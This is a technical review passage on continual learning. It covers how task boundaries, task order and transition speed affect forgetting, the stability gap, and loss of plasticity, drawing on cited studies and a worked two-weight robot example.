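To test different task divisions on real data, Filat and colleagues split 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days. For each of 100 internet addresses, a neural network used recent traffic to forecast the average duration of the address's connections in the next ten minutes. They compared plain fine-tuning, replay, EWC and learning without forgetting, which keeps a network's outputs close to those of an earlier copy.

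The table groups the results by cut so readers can compare the four methods within each cut. The values are squared errors multiplied by 1,000. Positive backward transfer means later training reduced the error on old tasks.

| Task length | Method | Average error | Backward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 9 days | Replay | 13.04 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
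| 9 days | EWC | 13.43 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| 9 days | Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 30 days | Fine-tuning | 10.58 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 30 days | Replay | 10.88 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 30 days | EWC | 10.77 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 30 days | Learning without forgetting | 10.52 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 44 days | Fine-tuning | 30.38 | −5.65 | 5.71 |
| 44 days | Replay | 30.88 | −1.95 | 2.15 |
| 44 days | EWC | 26.95 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
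| 44 days | Learning without forgetting | 27.04 | 0.62 | −0.54 |

Task length changed the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. Replay had the best backward transfer with 9-day tasks, but with 44-day tasks its backward transfer was negative, while EWC and learning without forgetting still had positive backward transfer. EWC had the highest average error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks, though its error was only slightly lower than that of learning without forgetting.

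These differences have causes besides scoring. The program made repeated passes over each task until the error on held-out data stopped improving, so the cut affected even plain fine-tuning. Each cut also had its own test examples. The units differed too, because the program divided each task's target values by the largest one in that task's training data. Longer tasks usually contain a higher maximum, so this scaling would tend to make their errors smaller and doesn't explain the jump at 44 days.

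Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a cut before training anything. To compare two cuts, they measure how much the distances between neighbouring tasks differ and how much those between tasks further apart differ, then combine the two:

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{near}^2 + \tfrac12 D_{far}^2}$$

Their *boundary-profile sensitivity* is the average $D$ between a cut and versions of it in which each boundary moves at random by up to a day. It averaged 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, but varied a lot between addresses. After they shifted all the boundaries by two days, the values were 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05.

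Filat and colleagues conclude that shorter tasks make a benchmark more fragile, but shorter tasks would probably be more sensitive to a fixed shift in any case, since one day is 11% of a 9-day task and only about 2% of a 44-day one. The structural distances were also a poor guide to how far the results would differ. The 30-day and 44-day cuts were the closest pair by this measure, at 0.75, yet every method had its largest difference in error between them. A low sensitivity therefore means only that small boundary shifts leave the distances between tasks much the same, and another reasonable task length might still favour a different method.

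### One path, different tasks and orders

Korte and colleagues had more control over the data, because their teacher network follows a fixed path. They placed 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced tasks on this path and trained a student network on each in turn. They always used 10,000 training examples in total, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200. The student made ten passes over each task's examples, and the results are averages over five random initialisations.

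With 50 tasks, the student retained the parts of the path most like the final task better than it did with fewer tasks, even when it had trained on them much earlier. It did worse on the parts least like the final task. Dividing the same path into more tasks makes the jumps smaller, so this is close to a test of abrupt against gradual change by interpolation, except that each task is also shorter. Korte and colleagues tested the student only after the last task, so a high error could mean that it forgot a task or never learned it well from 200 examples.

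They then reordered the same 50 tasks. Running the path backwards reversed the pattern of errors, and shuffling the tasks removed any link between a task's place on the path and how well the student retained it. A longer path also raised the student's error, so a designer can change the result by altering the number of tasks, their order or the length of the path, even if the learning method stays the same.

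Task order also affects how language models score. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten biomedical text tasks in eight different orders. With plain fine-tuning, the final average accuracy ranged from 19.4% to 36.2% depending only on the order. Replay scored 58.1% against 53.3% for a simple weight penalty in one order, but 60.9% against 69.9% in another. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared methods within each order before combining the results, so that an easy order could not favour one method.

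### What a fair comparison has to match

The robot in the month-long floor test gets only one day on the fully dry floor. If it forgets its dry-floor gait sooner than the robot in the overnight test, the reason may be that it learned the gait less well. A fair comparison would let both robots learn the dry floor equally well before anything changes, and give both enough practice on the same ice at the end.

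The abrupt and gradual tests also have to use the same number of updates. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on twenty rotations of the MNIST digits. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass over each task and −0.40 with five, where accuracy is measured from 0 to 1. With EWC, going from one pass to five improved it from −0.19 to −0.11. An abrupt test that allows more passes than a gradual one can therefore make forgetting look worse for one method and better for another. Lanzillotta and colleagues match the number of updates and the batch size, but not the memory needed to store old data. Zeng and colleagues also report the computing time.

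Two sequences with the same number of updates can still differ in how many examples they give each task. With mixing, a linear ramp centred on the original switch point keeps each task's total the same, because the new task gains as many examples before the midpoint as it loses afterwards. With interpolation, some of the updates have to go to intermediate versions. Repeating examples can also affect results. When Sun and colleagues let a task's examples repeat before the program had used them all, most methods improved on two datasets and got worse on a third.

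The hidden rehearsal that comes with mixing tasks can raise scores on its own. When Sun and colleagues increased the overlap between tasks in their set of scientific papers, the area under the curve for plain training rose from 10.6% to 21.9% with no change in the method. *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019) found that a network generally did better when classes arrived gradually than when they switched sharply. That result could be due to slower change, to rehearsal, or to both. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* used a partial control, keeping an average of two classes per batch in both the sharp and the blurred streams.

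Earlier conditions should return equally often, and after equal delays, in the abrupt and gradual tests. Otherwise an agent may do better in one test only because it remembers those conditions, as it can when a slip probability follows a sine wave. Changing the conditions in only one direction avoids this problem.

The designer can also bias the comparison by tuning the learner on only one kind of change. For example, a learning rate chosen for abrupt switches may be too high for slow drift, where it makes the learner react to noise with little benefit. One fair option is to tune separately for each schedule, using the same number of trials and streams kept out of the final test. Another is to use the same settings everywhere, which shows how a learner copes when its developer doesn't know what kind of change to expect. The tuning score should also match what the test is meant to measure,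 since settings chosen for final accuracy may lead to slow recovery.

Finally, the learner needs the same information about task boundaries in the abrupt and gradual sequences. If EWC gets a signal at an abrupt switch but none during a slow change, the test varies the information it receives as well as the speed of change. The designer can withhold the signal in both sequences, or give it in both at regular intervals unrelated to the change.

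### A design with three distances and four widths

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more settings. For the robot, the designer could combine three total falls in friction with four transition widths. Every robot starts with thirty days at a friction of 0.8. The friction then falls by 0.15, 0.30 or 0.60, in equal nightly steps over 1, 15, 30 or 60 nights, and stays at its final value until day 120. The table shows the fall per night:

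| Total fall | 1 night | 15 nights | 30 nights | 60 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All twelve versions have the same number of days and the same number of updates per day. The designer never tells the learner about the change. Every version uses the same random seeds, so ten seeds would require 120 runs. The designer regularly tests frozen copies of the learner at all four reference frictions, which gives the accuracy curves without giving the learner extra practice.

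Comparing versions along a row shows the effect of transition width for a fixed distance, and comparing them down the first column shows the effect of distance when every change is abrupt. The three versions that fall by 0.01 a night have the same speed but different distances and durations. If they give similar results, speed probably matters more than distance.

Because the design tests more than one total fall, it also shows whether abruptness is worse for large changes. Suppose that at day 120 the robot can walk 5 metres less on the dry floor after a one-night change than after a 60-night change when the total fall is 0.15, and 20 metres less when it is 0.60. The shortfall from abruptness is then 15 metres greater for the larger fall.

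Testing every robot at the end of day 120 holds total practice constant, but not practice on the final floor. By then, every robot has been away from the fully dry floor for 90 days, but the one-night robots have had 90 days on the final floor and the 60-night robots only 31. To compare robots with equal practice on the final floor, the designer should also test each one after its first 31 days there, which falls on day 61, 75, 90 or 120, depending on how long the change took.

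Three sets of control runs would help to explain any difference:

- A robot that stays on the dry floor shows how much performance changes over 120 days when the floor doesn't.
- A robot that gets the same intermediate floors in random order shows whether the order matters, or only the practice on those floors.
- A robot that gets a mixture of dry days and days on the final floor, with the share of the latter rising over the same number of nights, shows how much difference it makes to keep returning to the dry floor.

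Equal steps in friction may not be equally difficult, so before the main test the designer should put a robot trained on the dry floor straight onto each final floor and measure the immediate drop in performance. The distances should also come from a single kind of change. In results that Wibowo and colleagues collected for a simulated running robot, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut performance by 84% when it affected the robot's observations, but by only 34% when it affected its actions.

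To measure the value of a warning, the designer can repeat the whole set and announce the first night of the change in every version. The warned and unwarned robots in each version get the same floors, so comparing them isolates the effect of the announcement.

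## What an abrupt switch shows: collapse, recovery and speed of adaptation

When a task changes in a single step, the researcher knows which update was the last on the old task and which was the first on the new one, and so can separate the effect of the change from the effect of learning. Testing a frozen copy of the learner on the new task at the switch measures the immediate drop in performance. For example, when the robot steps onto ice with its dry-floor stride of 5, its loss jumps from 0 to 9 before any training. Testing again after each training step shows how fast it adapts. The first three steps on ice reduce the loss to 5.76, then 3.69, then 2.36.

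Testing the learner on the old task over the same steps shows how much its performance there drops as it learns the new one. The dry floor hasn't changed, so any drop in performance on it comes from the updates.

### A drop within the first few updates

De Lange and colleagues discovered the stability gap by testing old tasks after every update rather than only at the end of each task. With plain fine-tuning on the five pairs of MNIST digits, accuracy fell by an average of 86 points within ten updates and never recovered. With replay, accuracy recovered after a sharp drop, and the lowest accuracy on old tasks averaged 73.0%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on every old task fell to zero at some point, even with replay. They also found the gap in a network that learned to recognise spoken words. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a similar finding for language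 models during continued pre-training on new text.

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by looking at the old and new tasks' gradients separately. By the end of the old task, the network has almost no error left on the stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero and the first updates depend almost entirely on the new task. Once these updates have damaged the old skill, the network makes errors on the stored examples again and their gradient pulls the weights back, so replay preserves the old skill partly by relearning it.

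A robot with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it can sense ice. The first weight sets its stride on every floor, and the robot adds the second weight only on ice. After training on the dry floor, the weights are 5 and 0. The robot then trains on both floors together, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss equal to the sum of the losses on the two floors:

| Training step | Stride on dry floor | Loss on dry floor | Stride on ice | Loss on ice |
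|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 4.40 | 0.36 | 3.80 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 4.16 | 0.71 | 3.20 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 4.09 | 0.83 | 2.89 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 0.37 | 2.38 | 0.14 |
| 33 | 4.90 | 0.01 | 2.06 | 0.00 |

The weights end up near 5 and −3, which suit both floors perfectly. Before that, the robot's dry-floor gait gets worse for three steps and takes about thirty more to recover, even though the robot practises on the dry floor throughout.

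The same explanation applies to methods that don't store examples. EWC penalises moving the weights away from their old values, but at the switch they haven't moved yet, so the penalty has no effect on the first update. Learning without forgetting compares the network's outputs with those of an earlier copy, and at the switch the two are identical. De Lange and colleagues found a gap with both methods. Gradient Episodic Memory, which stores examples and adjusts any update that conflicts with them, had a larger gap than replay on the pairs of MNIST digits.

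A bigger memory doesn't remove the gap either. De Lange and colleagues still saw a gap when they stored every past example, though the drop was smaller. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on all the data from every task so far, and its accuracy on the first task still fell severely at each switch. They conclude that researchers need to change how the network gets from one solution to the next, as well as improve the training objective.

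### Agents that keep training on every task

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in agents trained on two simple balancing problems. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. InvertedPendulum is similar, but the agent also chooses how hard to push. In both, the state $s$ is four numbers describing the position and motion of the cart and pole.

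Each task presents these four numbers differently. The agent's input on task $i$ is

$$x_i = \begin{bmatrix} T_i s \\ e_i \end{bmatrix}$$

where $T_i$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the state and may also reflect it, and $e_i$ is a label that identifies the task. With three tasks, the label has three numbers, so the agent receives seven in all. The transformation keeps all the information in the state and all the distances between states, while the physics, the actions and the rewards stay the same. It is like giving the robot a new camera on the same floor.

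They tested DQN and a version of SAC on CartPole, and DDPG and standard SAC on InvertedPendulum. When a new task began, the agent kept training on all the earlier ones, with equal amounts of experience from each. For the first 30,000 steps of each task, they tested the agent on every task every 15 steps, averaging the reward over 15 attempts. They ran each algorithm with 50 random seeds, separate from those used to choose the learning rates.

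With all four algorithms, performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one switch and then recovered partly or completely. In these runs, Pusch and colleagues cleared the stored experience at each switch, collected 1,000 new steps from each task, and reset the optimiser, which turns gradients into updates. These resets could have caused the drop, so they repeated the runs without them. The drop remained, as it did when they reset the agents' exploration settings at each switch.

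The agents had full access to their old tasks and a label identifying the current task, so neither missing data nor confusion between tasks explains the drop. But every switch was abrupt, so the experiment can't show whether a slower change would have prevented it. A designer could test this by turning one transformation into the next through a series of small rotations, which works unless exactly one of the two includes a reflection.

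### The route between two solutions

In the two-weight example, the drop is avoidable because one route from the old weights to the new ones doesn't pass through bad solutions. If the first weight stays at 5 and only the second falls from 0 to −3, the dry-floor loss stays at zero throughout. Gradient descent doesn't take this route because changing both weights reduces the total loss faster at first.

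Pusch and colleagues looked for such routes in their agents. They saved the weights at the end of each task, mixed the saved versions in varying proportions, and tested the resulting agents on the first task. For both versions of SAC, agents on the straight line between two saved versions performed about as well as the saved versions themselves, although performance had dropped sharply during training. For DDPG, performance fell along the line, but by less than in training. For DQN, the drop in training was no larger than the drop along the line, so the test gives no evidence that a better route was available.

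Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also found a good straight route for image classifiers in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (2024). The drop therefore often results from how training proceeds and isn't necessary for learning the new task. It is still difficult to avoid, because researchers can draw the straight route only after training has reached the end point. Hess and colleagues tried to improve the route by combining replay with the kind of update correction used in Gradient Episodic Memory, but found no clear and consistent benefit.

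### Whether the sharpness of the switch causes the drop

The size of the change matters. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three versions of MNIST, each rotated by a fixed angle from the one before. When they raised this angle from 10 to 80 degrees, the average lowest accuracy on old tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%, while the final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points. Every switch took a single step, so these drops come from the distance between tasks rather than the length of the transition.

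However, the gap also appears when the tasks don't differ. Kamath and colleagues trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, then continued training it on both halves. The new half contained the same kinds of pictures as the old one, yet the network's accuracy on test images fell from 89% to 74%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 65% to 38%, or to 20% when the network continued training on only the new half.

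Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, found similar drops when they divided image datasets into ten blocks with the same mix of classes. They suggest that the network fits each block so closely that even new images from the same source cause large errors, which lead to large updates that damage what the network had learned. Kamath and colleagues' results fit this account because each early update improved accuracy on its own batch while accuracy on the test images fell.

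Lee and Storkey also estimated how much of the lasting loss in accuracy comes from the change in classes. A network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once reached 73.7% accuracy. With a strong replay method, it reached 63.4% when the data came in ten blocks with the same mix of classes, and 53.0% when each block had different classes. About half of the lost accuracy therefore came from splitting the data into blocks. Gradual task changes would not remove this half if the new examples still arrived in large blocks.

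Limiting how far the weights move can also reduce forgetting, even if the switch stays abrupt. In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) set a soft limit on how far the weights may move from their values at the end of the previous task. A pull back towards the old values strengthens when the weights exceed the limit and weakens when they are well within it. They tested this on 100 tasks, each with two classes of picture, training only a small set of weights added to a frozen network. Final average accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 0.7% for the same network trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, and no protection against forgetting. This result concerns lasting forgetting rather than the temporary drop.

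Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) studied this temporary drop, called the stability gap, in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*. Networks trained on all tasks so far still had pronounced gaps with Adam and another common optimiser. A method modelled on the brain chemical noradrenaline, which adjusts the network's gain during training, made the gaps smaller without changing the abrupt switches.

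### Phasing in the new task

A researcher can also soften the switch inside the training program, even if the world changes in one step. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, start training on the old objective $J_{old}$ and move gradually to the new one, $J_{new}$:

$$J = (1-\alpha)J_{old} + \alpha J_{new}, \qquad \alpha = \min(k/\tau, 1)$$

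Here $k$ is the number of updates since the switch and $\tau$ is the length of the ramp. The program needs some old data to estimate the old objective, and it also needs the time of the switch.

To measure the effect on the stability gap, they trained a network on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and gave each example its own ramp. If $\rho$ is the final weight of a stored example and $a$ rises from 0 to 1 over $\tau$ updates, then

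$$w_{new} = a(1-\rho), \qquad w_{stored} = (1-a)(1-\rho) + a\rho$$

where $w_{stored}$ applies to examples from the task that has just ended. With $\rho$ at 0.4 and a ramp of 100 updates, a new example has a weight of 0 at the switch, 0.3 after 50 updates and 0.6 after 100. An example from the previous task goes from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4. Patil and colleagues report that the ramp substantially reduced the temporary drop compared with a hard switch.

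The two-weight robot behaves the same way. If the weight on ice rises from 0.1 to 1 over ten steps while the weight on the dry floor falls from 1.9 to 1, the dry-floor loss peaks at 0.50 instead of 0.83. But the robot learns more slowly on ice, where its loss after three steps is 5.8 instead of 0.8.

The ramp also gives the old task more weight early on, so the smaller drop could come from extra rehearsal rather than a smoother change. Another of Patil and colleagues' experiments separates the two. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it on other kinds of images, such as sketches and paintings. One version mixed in ImageNet at a constant weight of 0.5 for part of the training and then stopped. The other lowered the weight of ImageNet steadily from 1 to 0 over the same period, which gives it the same total weight. These are the final accuracies,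 in per cent:

| Share of training that included ImageNet | ImageNet, constant weight | ImageNet, ramp | New images, constant weight | New images, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard switch) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 5% | 51.5 | 50.3 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| 25% | 79.0 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| 100% | 83.9 | 83.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

Both versions retained far more than the hard switch, and the ramp retained no more than the constant weight. So the rehearsal preserved the old skill, while the smoother change helped at most slightly on the new images. These are accuracies at the end of training, so the ramp could still have reduced a temporary drop during it.

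A ramp can also improve learning of the new task. Patil and colleagues trained a small network on 100 versions of CIFAR-10 in turn, with 20,000 updates each, and scored it only on the current version. Ramping between versions raised accuracy whether the pixels or the labels were shuffled. The best ramp lasted 500 updates for shuffled pixels and 5,000 for shuffled labels, and a ramp that lasted the whole task did much worse. Phasing in the new loss without any old data worked about as well for shuffled pixels, which suggests that smaller early updates were enough in that case, but it had little effect for shuffled labels.

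Patil and colleagues trained agents on recorded experience, then let them practise in simulated walking, maze and hand-control tasks. These agents also did better with a ramp, scoring 77.6 overall compared with 58.2 with a hard switch. Patil and colleagues chose the ramp length for each group of tasks using results on those same tasks, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

### Intermediate environments and shorter plateaus

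Another way to soften a switch is to put easier environments before the hardest one. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, built a program that generates such sequences. In their test, a fire engine must cross an 8-by-8 grid without entering a burning square. The agent learned a table of the expected reward for each move in each square. It trained for 50,000 steps on each of six generated grids, from easy to hard, switching abruptly from one to the next.

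Agents that started on any of the first four grids and worked through the rest reached the goal on the hardest grid in every test. An agent that trained only on the last two grids never reached it, nor did one that trained for 300,000 steps on the hardest grid alone. After a change of grid, the agents' total reward stopped rising for a while. Liu and David report that these plateaus were shorter for agents that had trained on more intermediate grids, and suggest that smaller gaps between environments speed up adaptation.

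The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because its shorter sequences were made by removing grids from the beginning. The agent that started on the fourth grid faced the same last two changes as the agent that started on the first, so the changes between its grids were no larger. It did have less practice, because the other agent had trained for 150,000 steps before it reached the fourth grid.

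The plateaus are also an imperfect measure of adaptation. After each change, the program made the agent move entirely at random and then gradually reduced the randomness, so this reset caused some of the lost reward. Liu and David compared the plateaus by looking at the reward curves, and all the sequences came from a single generated set of grids.

They also trained agents on 30 random sequences of six grids. With 50,000 steps per grid, these agents reached the goal on the hardest grid 47% of the time, or 43% when the grids ran from easy to hard. Sorting the grids by difficulty therefore didn't help, and some other property of the generated set must explain its success. The experiment shows that one well-chosen sequence can make a hard task learnable. A researcher could test whether larger steps lengthen the plateaus by removing grids from the middle of the sequence while keeping the total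 amount of training the same.

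## Whether networks lose the ability to learn when change is gradual

A network that adapts well to a single task switch may learn less and less well after dozens or hundreds of them, sometimes until it does no better than guessing. This decline is called loss of plasticity. Psychologists showed it in neural networks around 2000, and in 2024 Dohare and colleagues showed it in modern networks under a wide range of settings.

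Most tests for loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn, change the task in a single step. Liu and Mou made the changes gradual and found that networks largely kept their ability to learn. They conclude that loss of plasticity is an artifact of abrupt change, and so not a major concern in a world that mostly changes slowly. Gradual transitions helped a lot in their experiments, but some of the benefit may come from side effects of blending the tasks. Networks can also lose plasticity when nothing in the task changes suddenly.

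### Hundreds of abrupt switches

In Dohare and colleagues' Continual ImageNet test, a network learns to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, and then moves on to another pair, such as stop signs and school buses. It makes 250 passes over 1,200 training images for each pair. The pairs don't get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they were slightly better or worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

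Another of their tests shuffles the pixels of the MNIST digits 800 times. Accuracy rose over the first few shufflings and then fell steadily. They also varied how often the shuffling changed, from every 10,000 images to every million, and accuracy still fell across tasks when the changes were least frequent. This test varies task duration but not transition width, because every change moves all the pixels at once.

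As these networks got worse at learning, their weights grew, their hidden units became more redundant, and many units died. A dead unit outputs zero for every example, so its gradient is also zero and its incoming weights stop changing. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the loss of plasticity. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds a little random noise to them, also reduced it.

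### The same tests with gradual transitions

Liu and Mou used four kinds of task sequence. Two are familiar ones that give every image a new random label or shuffle the pixels. They added two text tests. In the first, the network memorises arbitrary pairs of random character strings. The second, Bigram Cipher, has a rule that the network can apply to new text. Each letter gets a secret number, and the output letter's number is the sum of the current and previous letters' numbers, wrapping round to zero after the highest number. With 26 letters numbered from 0, a 10 followed by a 20 gives 30, which wraps round to 4. Each new task reassigns the numbers.

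For the abrupt sequences, the study tested an unprotected network and four methods for preserving plasticity: L2 regularisation, Shrink and Perturb, spectral regularisation (which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input) and ReDO (which resets inactive units). Each method was tuned separately for each benchmark. The gradual sequences used the label fading, pixel blending or task sampling described earlier, with 50 steps per transition. All results are averages over five random seeds.

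| Benchmark | Network | Unprotected, abrupt change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled MNIST | Four layers of 256 units | Training accuracy falls from 100% to chance after about 50 tasks | Slight decline after task 35 |
| Relabelled CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18, with 11 million weights | Accuracy falls | Label fading largely prevents the fall |
| Random text pairs | One block of T5-small, a language model | Accuracy falls | Task sampling largely prevents the fall |
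| Shuffled EMNIST (handwritten characters) | Four layers of 256 units | Test accuracy drops by about 10% over 100 tasks | Best two methods at task 100 |
| Bigram Cipher | One block of T5-small | Test score falls to 20% after 50 tasks | As good as the best rival methods |

They then varied the step size on relabelled MNIST and Bigram Cipher. With a step of 1, which is an abrupt switch, performance dropped markedly after 20 tasks on MNIST and after 12 on the cipher. A step of 0.5 reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 preserved progressively more plasticity, and at 0.02 accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout.

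The benefit was smallest on shuffled EMNIST, where networks lost little plasticity and all the rival methods also worked well. Liu and Mou suggest that when only the pixel positions change, a network can reuse image features it has already learned. They left out another kind of network, the vision transformer, because it didn't lose plasticity on shuffled images when they trained it well.

Abrupt change wasn't always harmful in the relabelling tests either. With L2 regularisation, ResNet-18 kept almost perfect training accuracy through abrupt relabelling on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the same penalty didn't help the smaller network on MNIST. Whether an abrupt sequence destroys plasticity therefore depends heavily on the network and how it is trained.

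### Staying in the same valley

Liu and Mou also offer a theorem to explain why gradual change helps. It treats the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, in which a good solution is the bottom of a valley. The argument has three steps:

1. If the weights start inside a bowl-shaped valley, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate stays inside it and reaches the bottom.
2. A small task change stretches or squeezes the landscape slightly. The valley keeps almost the same shape, and its bottom moves only a little.
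3. Weights that were close to the old bottom are therefore still inside the new valley, so training can take them to the new bottom. The same argument then covers the next small change, and so on.

In symbols, the new loss is $g(\theta) = f(W\theta)$, where $f$ is the old loss and $W$ is a matrix that stretches or squeezes the landscape. This moves the bottom of the valley from $\theta^*$ to $W^{-1}\theta^*$. If the valley has radius $r$, the theorem allows a relative change of up to

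$$\epsilon = \frac{r-c}{r-c+\lVert\theta^*\rVert}$$

where $c$ is a margin that sets how close to the old bottom the weights must be before the change.

Suppose the robot's best stride is 5 decimetres, its valley extends 1 decimetre on either side of that, and $c$ is 0.5. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.5/5.5, or about 9%, so the best stride can move to 4.55 in one change. Squeezing the landscape also narrows the valley by 9%. Ten such changes, with $c$ shrinking in proportion, bring the best stride below 2, and the robot can follow each one. If the best stride went from 5 to 2 in one change, the robot would start outside the new valley and could get stuck in a different valley.

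The theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Stretching the loss landscape doesn't change the lowest possible loss, so the new task always has a solution exactly as good as the old one, and a small change keeps that solution nearby. Liu and Mou's own label fading breaks this assumption because it changes the lowest possible loss, which no choice of $W$ can do. With ordinary labels, the lowest possible loss is zero. After one step of 0.02, the target is 96.4% for the old class and 0.4% for each of the other nine, so the lowest possible loss is about 0.23. At the midpoint, where all ten classes have equal targets, it is 2.30.

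The condition on $W$ is also too loose as written, because it limits how much $W$ can stretch the landscape but allows any rotation or flip. For the robot's single weight, $W = -1$ satisfies the condition because it stretches nothing, but it moves the best stride from 5 to −5. The proof requires $W$ to be close to the identity matrix, which leaves every weight unchanged.

Liu and Mou acknowledge that real losses may not have the smooth, bowl-shaped valleys they assume. Their MNIST network has a layer normalisation step that cancels any overall scaling of the weights before it. Scaling those weights therefore leaves the loss essentially unchanged, so the valley is flat in that direction.

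A bigger gap is that the theorem doesn't explain why learning gets worse over time. The first abrupt switch can leave the weights outside the new valley, just as later ones can, but the MNIST network went through about 20 tasks before its accuracy dropped much. Something that the theorem doesn't include must build up in the network between the second task and the fiftieth.

### Other effects of the blending

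The amount of training may differ between the abrupt and gradual sequences. Liu and Mou trained all methods on relabelled MNIST for 240 passes per task, or 2,400 updates at their batch size. They don't say whether the gradual learner spreads these updates over its 50 steps, at 48 updates each, or gets 2,400 at every step. In the second case, it would get 120,000 updates per transition, which is 50 times as much training. A network that had come to learn much more slowly could still reach full accuracy with that many updates.

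Label fading may also act as a soft reset, because training on uniform labels at the midpoint clears the old labels from the network's outputs. This is milder than restarting from random weights, since the hidden layers may keep useful features.

The blended labels also regularise the network. With ordinary labels, a network that already classifies every image correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which tends to make its weights grow. When the target is 55% for one class and 5% for each of the others, the loss is lowest when the favoured class's raw output is about 2.4 higher than each of the others, and a larger gap raises the loss. Dohare and colleagues link large weights to slower learning, so blended labels could preserve plasticity by limiting weight growth, even without a gradual change.

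With a step of 0.5, the labels go from old to uniform to new in two jumps, so the network gets the soft reset with very little gradual change. This helped, but finer steps helped more, so the soft reset may explain part of the benefit on MNIST. The rest could come from smoother change or, if each step had its own 2,400 updates, from extra training.

Task sampling has no uniform midpoint, but it keeps old examples in the training data for most of each transition. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) give evidence in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* that replay itself can prevent loss of plasticity. Pixel blending avoids both complications because it doesn't clear the labels or replay the original old images, but Liu and Mou tested it only on shuffled EMNIST, the benchmark with the least plasticity loss.

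A useful control would train a network on the blended labels in random order, like the control run with the floors in random order. If that network also kept its plasticity, the labels would be a more likely cause than the smooth path between tasks.

Liu and Mou's measurements inside the networks don't settle the question. Finer steps left fewer inactive units and a less sharply curved loss landscape, as their explanation predicts, but regularisation could have the same effects. Such measurements can also be poor indicators of a network's ability to learn. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested weight size, redundancy and dead units as possible causes of plasticity loss, with largely negative results. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) gives mathematical counterexamples in which widely used measures fail to predict how well a network will learn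 its next task.

### The optimiser's part in the collapse

Liu and Mou trained all their networks with Adam, which may itself make abrupt switches more harmful. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size, which keeps its updates about the same size whatever the scale of the loss. With the usual settings, the average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the size estimate roughly the last 1,000. When gradients suddenly grow, the average grows faster than the size estimate, so the updates become too large.

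*Adam on Local Time* (2024) calculates that the first update after a very large jump in the gradient is about 3.2 times the intended size. If the gradient stays large, the same formulas give a peak of about 6.6 times the intended size after a dozen updates. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this kind of instability and of why Adam works better under task changes with a larger $\epsilon$, the small constant it adds to its estimate of the gradient's size.

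Label fading makes the jump in the gradient much smaller. If a network is certain that an image belongs to class 3 and the label abruptly changes to 7, the gradient at its outputs (its probabilities minus the targets) is 1 for class 3 and −1 for class 7. If the label instead fades with a first step of 0.02, the largest difference is 0.036, about 28 times smaller.

However, Adam reacts to the relative size of a jump, so even a small one can cause an overshoot if the gradient was close to zero before it. The risk depends on the number of updates per step, which is uncertain. With 48 updates, Adam's size estimate still reflects the previous 20 or so steps, so the next small jump is not unusually large by comparison, but with 2,400, the last jump has mostly faded from the estimate by the time the next one arrives.

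Adam can't be the whole explanation, because Dohare and colleagues found plasticity loss on both Continual ImageNet and shuffled MNIST with plain or momentum-based gradient descent. Adam made plasticity loss much worse on shuffled MNIST. For the simulated ant with changing friction, specially tuned Adam settings reduced plasticity loss but didn't remove it. Patil and colleagues' test with shuffled labels also suggested that smaller early updates aren't always enough. Repeating Liu and Mou's relabelling test with plain gradient descent would show how much of the collapse on MNIST is due to Adam.

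### Losing plasticity without a sudden change

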